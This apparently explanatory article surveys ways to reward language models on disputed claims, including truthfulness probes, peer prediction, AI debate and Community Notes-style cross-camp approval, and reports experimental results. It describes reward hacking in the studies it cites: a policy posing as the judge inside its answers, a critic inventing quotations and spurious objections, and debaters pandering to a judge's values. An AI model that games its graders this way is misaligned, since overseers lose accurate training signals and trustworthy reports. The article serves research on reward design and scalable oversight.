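A language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can contain information that its answers don't express. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one piece of that information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT for correcting its own false statements.

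One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the policy has to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and their estimates are the main part of the reward. The original model also grades the text for legibility and relevance.

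When it kept the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy itself becoming more truthful. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the corrections, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the reduction didn't come from saying less.

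Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check by web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so they used Gemma's activations to estimate how likely Gemini was to find a claim false after a web search. Gemini also graded the final results, so if the probes learned its mistakes, the results could still look like an improvement. On the employment statement, such probes would reflect whatever Gemini concluded from the studies it happened to find. A designer could train them only on settled facts, but then nobody could check what they were measuring on disputed claims.

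If a probe reads the policy's own activations, the policy can also learn to earn reward by altering them while still making false claims. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by applying the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so the policy could influence the reward only through what it wrote. The policy might still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy. They found no sign of this after 360 training steps, but they accept that more training could change the result.

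### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these rewards distinguishes a shared error from shared knowledge. Suppose Congress raised the federal minimum wage last month. Every model whose training data ended before then would still answer $7.25. The vote would be unanimous, the answer would be consistent with the models' other answers, each model's answer would predict the others', and a probe would probably show high confidence. A designer could catch the mistake by looking up the law.

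No such check exists for the employment statement, and language models are trained on much of the same research about it. If journals had been more willing to publish studies that found job losses, models would all tend to favor that conclusion. They would also repeat the same textbook summaries and the same criticisms of particular studies. Their agreement would then measure what economists have written, and rewarding it would make the models nearly certain of a conclusion they had only modestly favored.

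Peer prediction can even pay more for a common source than for independent evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben stop investigating and both consult the same unreliable newsletter, so that they agree 95% of the time. If the forecaster knows this, Ana's average pay is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.50}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50}\approx0.49$$

This is more than seven times what she earned by investigating, even if the newsletter is no better than a coin toss.

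The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence against taking the objection too far. Those questions target errors that people often repeat, yet ICM's labels were almost as good as the answer key's. People also debunk popular misconceptions, so a large model can learn both the mistake and the correction. The employment statement has no accepted correction for the model to learn. A more informative test would be to run ICM on questions that experts once answered wrongly, using a model trained only on text from before they changed their minds.

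### Diverse pools, fixed anchors and early stopping

The most natural reply is to use a more diverse pool of models, which the second peer-prediction theorem supports in principle. In practice, models from different companies may not be diverse enough. Kohli's nine model judges, from seven families, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A designer could make the models more independent by giving each one a different part of the evidence, such as half of the available studies, and asking for an estimate based on that part alone. Agreement would then depend more on the studies and less on what the models remember. It still wouldn't reveal a bias that affects the whole literature.

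Fixed anchors limit how far rewarding agreement can move the policy. In the 55–45 example, the KL penalty compared each version of the policy with the previous one, so the odds of the majority answer multiplied with every new version. If the penalty always compares the policy with the original model, the odds multiply only once, and with $\beta=1$ the majority answer stops at 77%. A frozen probe and known answers to some of the questions are also anchors. Known answers largely prevented the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. But Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the original model produced much less improvement than votes from the current policy, even though they were nearly as accurate.

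Early stopping keeps the initial gain in accuracy and avoids the later fall, but a designer has to know when the fall begins. He et al. propose a warning measure, the step at which less than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. They say it needs no labels, but calculating that share requires the true answers. A designer could mix in settled questions about labour economics and stop when accuracy on them starts to fall. This would protect the model's general ability, but by then its answers to the employment statement could have moved from 55–45 to near unanimity.

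Rewarding agreement is therefore much easier to defend where wrong answers are likely to differ from one another, such as when calculating a year's pay at $7.25 an hour or extracting an estimate from a study. Even there, a designer should keep a sample of questions with known answers to detect errors the model makes consistently. For the disputed question itself, the designer can record how often the model gives each answer without using those frequencies in the reward.

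## Rewarding answers that survive debate

In debate, the designer rewards one copy of a model for attacking another copy's answer, whereas rewarding agreement lets a shared mistake pass unchallenged. A judge decides which copy made the better case. The judge can be weaker than the debaters because it has to assess their arguments rather than find the answer alone.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

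Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model take opposite sides and make short statements in turn, and a human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the model trains by playing against itself.

Suppose debater A argues that a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment, and debater B argues that it doesn't. If the judge finishes with a probability $q$ that A is right, a simple reward is $q-0.5$ for A and $0.5-q$ for B. If $q$ is 75%, A earns +0.25 and B earns −0.25. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which the judge should stay at 50–50, leaving both debaters with zero reward, unless one side has made a complete case. This applies even if one side argued much better than the other.

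If the designer assigns the sides, this reward mainly teaches the model to argue, and the verdict serves as a label for the answer. The designer can instead let the policy choose its own answer and have a second copy, the critic, attack it. The reward then directly changes which answers the policy gives.

In theory, debate narrows a large question to a small one. B only has to point to the weakest step in A's argument, and the two then argue about that step until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle a much larger class of problems this way (PSPACE) than by checking answers directly (NP). In a small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But those debaters could only choose which real pixels to show,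 so they couldn't invent any.

### When a false claim is easier to defend

Debate assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identified this as the method's central assumption and asked whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

Debate fails if the simplest correct argument is too complicated for the judge to follow, as Bowman acknowledged. It can also fail when neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose A defends the employment statement with a statistical analysis that involves 100 small choices, one of them wrong. A judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. B can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but B could reasonably say the same about a sound analysis of the same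 length.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which B states a probability for each step instead of having to locate the bad one. Its guarantee holds only if small errors in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Arguments about employment may not meet that condition. A conclusion that requires four independent steps to be true is 66% likely if each step is 90% likely, but 41% likely if each is 80% likely.

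Loose wording gives a dishonest debater another advantage. If B cites hours worked, the dishonest debater, A, could say "employment" means the number of jobs, then switch to hours when B cites jobs. The designer can prevent this by setting the definitions before the debate starts.

### People judging disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the problem of contested statements. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, on questions such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

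Each judge gave an initial answer, then read three rounds of argument and could ask questions. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, and the judges couldn't open either kind. The table shows how accuracy changed over 448 sessions of each kind.

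| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores under debate and under a single adviser, so about half of it comes from the adviser lowering their scores. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions. Among sceptics, the gap between the two methods was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

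The comparison also favours debate because its judges were a selected group with prior practice. The adviser sessions came first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged. The gain from before to after each debate is less affected by this, but it was still measured on practised and unusually careful judges.

Model judges did about as well as people. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debate, and 78.5% when it was told to imitate one of the human judges and the debaters knew which one. The researchers repeated the test on 184 claims about climate change, using only model judges. Wrong advisers again reduced accuracy sharply. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on which side spoke first. The climate set is a weaker test because 146 of its claims were true, so a judge that always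 answered "true" would have scored 79%.

### Do model judges benefit?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported a less encouraging result for model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. Each human judge saw one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

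| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A single adviser did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

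The title somewhat overstates these results. Most of the models were already accurate before the debate, so they had little room to improve, and nearly all of them were still far more accurate than people afterwards. The human result is also modest. If a group starts below 50% and its members are mostly guessing, its accuracy will tend to rise towards 50% anyway, and 57.6% is not clearly better than chance for a group of this size. The evidence is better when people who read a debate before discussing it in groups are included, which raises accuracy after the debate to 61.3%. Among judgments with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, accuracy was 75.0%, but these were only 27.6% of the total. A designer could therefore give no reward when the judge is unsure, as Bowman suggested, though this would discard most debates.

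In a test that matters more for training, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic before it judged. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Debate moved Claude further towards what it already believed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

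Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when the judge has to give up a belief. On the employment statement, a model judge has already been trained on much of the research the debaters would cite, so its verdict may largely restate its prior view. A designer can test for this without knowing the answer by giving the judge the same debates twice, once with an instruction to start out believing that moderate rises reduce employment and once with the opposite instruction. If the verdicts follow the instructions, the arguments have little effect on the reward.

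### When a critic improves the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate gives better labels. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then marked the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge was given only the first model's defense of its answer.

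The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking among its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
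| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two model pairs where it didn't help, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and easy to test on a new pair.

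Where debate did help, it lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left its false-negative rate about the same. This is useful because false positives train the policy to repeat mistakes. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts and didn't improve them overall, so a designer who only needs labels can probably stop after one criticism. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on these labels.

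### Training a policy against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers that survived debate, using reinforcement learning in which a model judge supplies the reward (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution and, under a different prompt, a criticism of it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solution, it earned 0.75 and the criticism earned 0.25. The researchers used known answers to measure accuracy, but not to calculate the reward.

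Without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy kept most of its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from known answers, so debate closed this share of the gap:

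$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

Two points is a small improvement. The slower decline matters more to a designer who has no known answers to use in deciding when to stop.

The result depended on limiting the length of criticisms. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing criticisms above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. They think that without such measures, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy in mathematics, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

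Even with the limits, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and most of its written explanation, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the policy a rebuttal helped with the weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the stronger one. A critic trained to win may therefore need a rebuttal, which complicates the advice to stop after one criticism.

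### What this supports for the employment statement

The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but experts had settled them. They are more like a dispute about what the federal minimum wage is than one about whether raising it reduces employment. Mathematics and code are even less like the employment dispute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a quantitative social science project as its motivating example and notes that even an expert would find the full result very difficult to judge, but its contribution is theoretical.

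More importantly, neither debater has to lie in a debate about employment. A can cite real studies that find job losses, and B can cite others that find none. An advantage for truth-tellers doesn't help the judge choose between them when both are telling the truth. If their arguments are equally convincing, the judge will pick the side they already favoured. The policy will then learn to give that answer every time, just as it would learn the majority's answer from a panel's votes.

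The evidence better supports using a critic on the parts of an answer that a judge can check. The policy could write a full answer about the research, and the critic could object that the answer misreports a study, leaves out a well-known result or draws a conclusion stronger than its sources allow. The judge would need the studies, and would rule on each objection instead of on who is right about employment. The critic should lose reward for failed objections, since otherwise it can gain by raising as many as possible. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and the judge's own views could still influence whether a conclusion seems stronger than its sources allow.

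Before training, the designer should check that the critic finds more errors than the judge does alone. Labour economists could plant errors in sound summaries of published studies, and the designer could compare how often the critic and the unaided judge find them. If the critic does no better, the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate will use more resources without improving the reward.

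### Debating whether the minimum wage should rise

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, 145 in all, that had no correct answer. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Different models debated each question many times, with the sides exchanged, and the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. This suggests that its own values decided most of the verdicts, though some dilemmas had one side that was much easier to defend, so the arguments may explain part of that consistency.

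The rest of the verdict depended on things that shouldn't matter. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when each side argued both positions. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a debater's own, the debater often chose to argue the judge's side. A model trained on these verdicts to say whether the minimum wage should rise would probably learn the judge's politics and how to appeal to them.

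The transcript of such a debate is more useful than its verdict. It can show which factual claims survived checking, such as how many workers would get a raise, and what the two sides still disagreed about after accepting the same facts, such as how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs. A designer could reward an answer for getting those facts right and for stating the remaining disagreements in terms that each debater accepts, without rewarding either conclusion.

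## Rewarding approval from opposing groups

Human ratings are ordinarily pooled, so the reward on a divisive question mostly reflects the views of whichever side supplied more raters. A designer can instead reward agreement between people who usually disagree. An answer about whether the minimum wage should rise would then get little reward if only supporters of a rise liked it, and much more if opponents also found it acceptable.

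The largest working example of this idea is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers' ratings determine which corrections the public sees.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters mark a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The system doesn't ask about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they rate, by fitting a formula that Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

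$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$. The global mean $\mu$ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ reflects how generous rater $u$ is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score. On X, negative viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and positive ones to the right, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

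X displays a note if its score passes a threshold. The fitting procedure pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings scores low even if everyone who saw it approved. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes an additional filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

### Two notes and two camps

Suppose two camps of equal size rate two notes. Note A is approved by 90% of the first camp and 20% of the second, while note B is approved by 50% of each. A has the higher average approval, 55% to 50%, but B scores higher, 50% to 20%, if each note's score is the lower of its two approval rates.

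The Community Notes formula scores note A higher than note B. If the two camps' viewpoints are +1 and −1, $\mu$ is 0.5, and we ignore the rater terms and the pull towards zero, note A's ratings fit exactly with $i_n=0.05$ and $f_n=0.35$, because 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.90 and 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.35 = 0.20. Note B gets zero for both. When the camps are evenly matched, the note term $i_n$ equals average approval minus $\mu$.

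The formula corrects for uneven turnout. If 80% of the raters come from the first camp, A's raw approval rises to 76%, but its note term stays the same.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval, equal camps | 55% | 50% |
| Raw approval when 80% of raters are from the first camp | 76% | 50% |
| Note term | +0.05 | 0 |
| Approval in the less favourable camp | 20% | 50% |

This matters less to X, which wants notes with broad approval and can stop polarizing ones with its filter, but it matters a lot in training, because GRPO compares answers with one another. In a group of only A and B, the note term gives A an advantage of +1, while the rule based on the less favourable camp gives it −1. A designer who wants agreement should therefore choose a rule that rewards it directly.

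### Turning the score into a reward

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system then combines those predictions into an expected note term, which it uses as the policy's reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which to display.

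The paper is a proposal with no training experiment, but Li, De and colleagues identify two likely failures. A policy might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well researched but are false. It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest adding a reward for new styles and framings to counter blandness, and using debates between models to help raters spot errors.

Predicted ratings can miss errors that a volunteer would catch. A volunteer can open the link in a note and find that the source doesn't support it, but a model that predicts the volunteer's rating may be given only the text. If the designer rewards approval in the less favourable camp, the policy's reward also increases most when the model overestimates that camp's approval.

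### How model-written notes have done on X

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI accounts to propose notes, which people then rate. Li and Bakker ran one such account from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, drafted notes, and posted 1,614 of them on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI notes came from a pipeline built around existing models, not a policy trained on the ratings, so the trial doesn't test whether training for approval would produce misleading notes.

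Raters generally preferred the model's notes, but the improvement was uneven. The averages below come from the study's fitted model, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Human notes | Model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gap between left and right grew from about 0.03 to 0.11. The less favourable camp judged the model's notes barely better than the human ones.

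The model's notes also reached the public less often than human notes did (13.07% compared with 18.02%). Timing may be part of the reason. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and when a post had both kinds of note, the human one was usually first. The median model note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51, so the pull towards zero was stronger for the model's notes. For example, if two notes would each score 0.40 without the pull, and the pull has the weight of ten ratings, the note with 22 ratings scores 0.28 and the one with 51 scores 0.33.

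Li and Bakker tried to remove this handicap by recalculating the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human-written notes 0.18. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes passed the display threshold was not. Raters may also have learned from one note before judging the next.

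Purnell's analysis for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers 24 AI accounts over seven months. Only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. Among those, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

The success rate also leaves out notes that the polarization filter held back, the ones that most clearly failed to win approval from both camps. Purnell counts 22,499 AI notes that still needed more ratings and classes 7,040 of them as genuinely under-reviewed, which implies that the filter had blocked about 15,500. Counting those as failures would reduce the AI success rate from 88.8% to about 26%. Purnell gives no equivalent breakdown for human notes, so it is unclear how the human rate would compare.

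Across all notes, including those without a verdict, X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Li and Bakker's raw result was the reverse, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. On the posts in their trial, X displayed human notes about twice as often as it did overall. AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, but people also write notes on other posts, including many about cryptocurrency scams.

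These success rates measure approval, and an approved note can still be wrong. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), published by the Columbia Journalism Review, describes several errors in individual AI notes. One note claimed that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Another said that an event in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, although he was in office again. Raters approved neither note, which is evidence in the grader's favour. But screenshots of the Boston note still spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. These cases don't show how many errors the raters missed.

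Organized groups can try to influence the ratings too. CJR reported separately that a note refuting an unsupported claim lost its "helpful" status after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down. A reward that requires both camps' approval is especially vulnerable to this, because a campaign can block an answer by swaying only one camp's ratings.

### Training for political balance

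A designer can use a judge model to compare how the policy treats two camps, instead of recruiting people from both. In Anthropic's paired-prompt test, the model receives matching requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for and against raising the minimum wage in an essay. A judge measures refusals and hedging and grades the pair for even-handedness, which doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right.

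Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a reward on a similar idea in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, the reward depended only on how directly and thoughtfully the answer did what the user asked.

On the other half, it depended mainly on balance. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. The judge then placed the policy's answer on a five-point scale between the two, with the highest reward for the midpoint. To stop the policy from winning with evasive answers, the researchers multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness:

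$$r=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{helpful}}$$

Suppose an evasive answer gets 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a substantial but slanted answer gets 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the two rewards gives the evasive answer the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. Multiplying them instead puts the substantial answer ahead, 0.24 to 0.10, and gives zero to any answer that scores zero for helpfulness, however balanced it is.

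GPT-5.5 judged the trained model much more balanced in tone across paired topics, with a score of 61.5%, up from 20.9% before training. The model's helpfulness score on political prompts rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%. The helpfulness score is less informative about balance than it looks, because the judge grades each answer separately and averages the results, so a model can raise it by becoming more willing to argue for whatever the user wants.

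The midpoint also depends on the two answers that define the scale. If Gemini's right-leaning answers are milder than its left-leaning ones, the policy learns a midpoint that is left of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the quality of the answers, but they haven't tested answers written by people. A more basic problem for the employment statement is that the evidence may not support the midpoint between "rises destroy jobs" and "rises cost no jobs".

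In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) address a different situation, where the only available training data are partisan. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt stated the answer's viewpoint. At test time, the prompt instead asked for an "unbiased" answer, a label that had not appeared in training.

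This model scored 64.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the improvement came from matching each label to the right answer. But the original model, with no partisan training, scored 82.0%, so the labels limited the damage from the biased data without making that data worth using. The political experiment trained the model on example answers, with no reward, so it is only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning. It does suggest that a designer who collects feedback from partisan raters should record each rater's position.

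### Neutrality as balanced approval

Model judges can only estimate what opposing groups would accept. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the groups themselves. They start from the set of answers that can't gain approval on one side without losing some on the other, known as the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

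$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the frontier, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores. If notes A and B are the only candidates, both are on the frontier, and B is the neutral one because the gap between its two scores is 0 points, while A's is 70. Requiring the answer to be on the frontier rules out a useless answer that both sides dislike equally, as long as a better one is available.

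The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues on which people's values differ, including the minimum wage. Participants gave their position on an issue, then read one answer to a question about it and rated their approval on a five-point scale. The answers included normal responses from five companies' models, and responses in which GPT-5.4 argued for one side or gave each side a paragraph. The table shows average approval, where 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval.

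| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-sided answer scored only six points lower with each side than the answer that took that side. It met the definition of neutrality on 60% of issues, far more often than any other kind of answer. Ranking by average approval would also have put it first among the answers in the table, so in this study the choice between averaging and requiring agreement mattered less than in the example with notes A and B.

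The losses were much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion fell by 26 points when the answer included the other side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides. If many people feel that way, rewarding their approval would favor answers that leave out the other side's argument.

Designers may be able to reduce this problem by changing the wording of the question. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, including both sides lowered ratings by no more than two points on average. People can apparently accept that an answer is fair even when they wish it had agreed with them.

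### What can remain behind a neutral answer

A policy that gives neutral answers in testing may still give partisan ones in other conditions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. Tam used a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. Across 84 prompts, positions along this direction spanned about 1.75 in the original model and about 0.40 in the trained one. The trained model also gave balanced answers to the political prompts, where the original often took a side.

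The trained model still had the partisan direction, however. In earlier experiments that Tam recounts, pushing the model's activations along that direction produced partisan text and sometimes reversed the model's stance. Pushing along narrower features, such as one for anti-Biden rhetoric, changed the original model's answers but left the trained model's answers balanced.

This is a single small model, which Meta trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. A model also needs some partisan structure, because it can't describe both sides of a dispute without representing what distinguishes them. The practical concern is that a user who reveals their politics during a conversation might get answers that favour their side. Phan and colleagues tested only single exchanges and acknowledge that they could miss this. A designer can check for it by asking the model the same question about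 the minimum wage after a conversation in which the user seems to support a rise and after one in which the user seems to oppose it.

### False claims that both camps like

Rewarding cross-camp approval can favour a false answer over an accurate one even if every rating is sincere. Suppose an answer claims that Congress has exempted its own staff from the minimum wage. The claim is false because federal law has covered them since the 1990s, but it might appeal to people in both camps who distrust politicians. Suppose 75% of each camp approves. Another answer accurately summarizes a study that found job losses, and gets approval from 85% of those who oppose raising the minimum wage and 30% of those who support it. If the score is the lower of the two approval rates, the false answer scores 75% and the accurate one scores 30%.

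A common defence of this kind of reward is that it isn't meant to identify the truth. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, and that society benefits from having some AI models that people across a divide are willing to use. They restrict their definition to disputes over values, which have no single objective answer. They also suggest that having to satisfy both sides may encourage factual accuracy, but leave that to be tested.

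In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) defend the method as useful. They imagine one group inclined to believe a false claim and another inclined to doubt it. If only the doubters like a correction, it is probably accurate but won't persuade anyone who needs it. If only the believers like it, it probably doesn't correct the claim. A correction that both groups like is more likely to be accurate and persuasive.

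In one example, a White House post said that 750,000 manufacturing jobs had been created under President Biden. The approved note explained that this was true compared with 2021, but that the increase compared with 2020 was only about 150,000. Both camps could check the figures, and the note made a misleading statistic easier to interpret.

This defence assumes that at least one group can recognize the error. It doesn't apply to the claim about congressional staff if both groups believe it. It is also weak for the employment statement, where neither group can establish which answer is correct.

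### Using approval without voting on facts

The safest arrangement is to check the facts first and reward approval only for answers that pass. If the designer adds the two rewards, high approval can offset the inaccuracy of a popular falsehood. Multiplying them prevents this if a failed fact check scores zero. The claim about congressional staff would then receive no reward, even if everyone approved of it.

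This arrangement suits the statement that the minimum wage should rise. The designer would check the wage rate and any study findings against their sources, and supporters and opponents would each rate whether the answer presents their case fairly. The designer could use the lower rating as the reward. For the employment statement, economists who favour different research methods could rate whether the answer describes their evidence fairly, but their agreement shouldn't count as evidence about the effect on jobs.

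The designer also has to decide who belongs to each group. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue because views on matters such as labour unions didn't closely match a general liberal-conservative divide. Requiring approval from a small group that rejects every answer would give all answers nearly the same low reward, leaving the policy little to learn from. Leaving that group out avoids the problem, but then the designer is choosing whose disagreement affects the reward.

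## Measuring the grader's errors and predicting their effect on training

Every source of reward described so far makes mistakes, and a designer can estimate how often before training starts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of true answers the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of false answers it accepts. The difference, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index (J) and roughly predicts whether training will make the model more or less accurate.

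### Estimating the two rates

The designer needs a sample of answers with trusted labels. Suppose the sample contains 200 true and 200 false statements about economics, and the grader accepts 182 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. (These figures are invented, as are all the later ones for this grader.) Then

$$J=\frac{182}{200}-\frac{40}{200}=0.91-0.20=0.71$$

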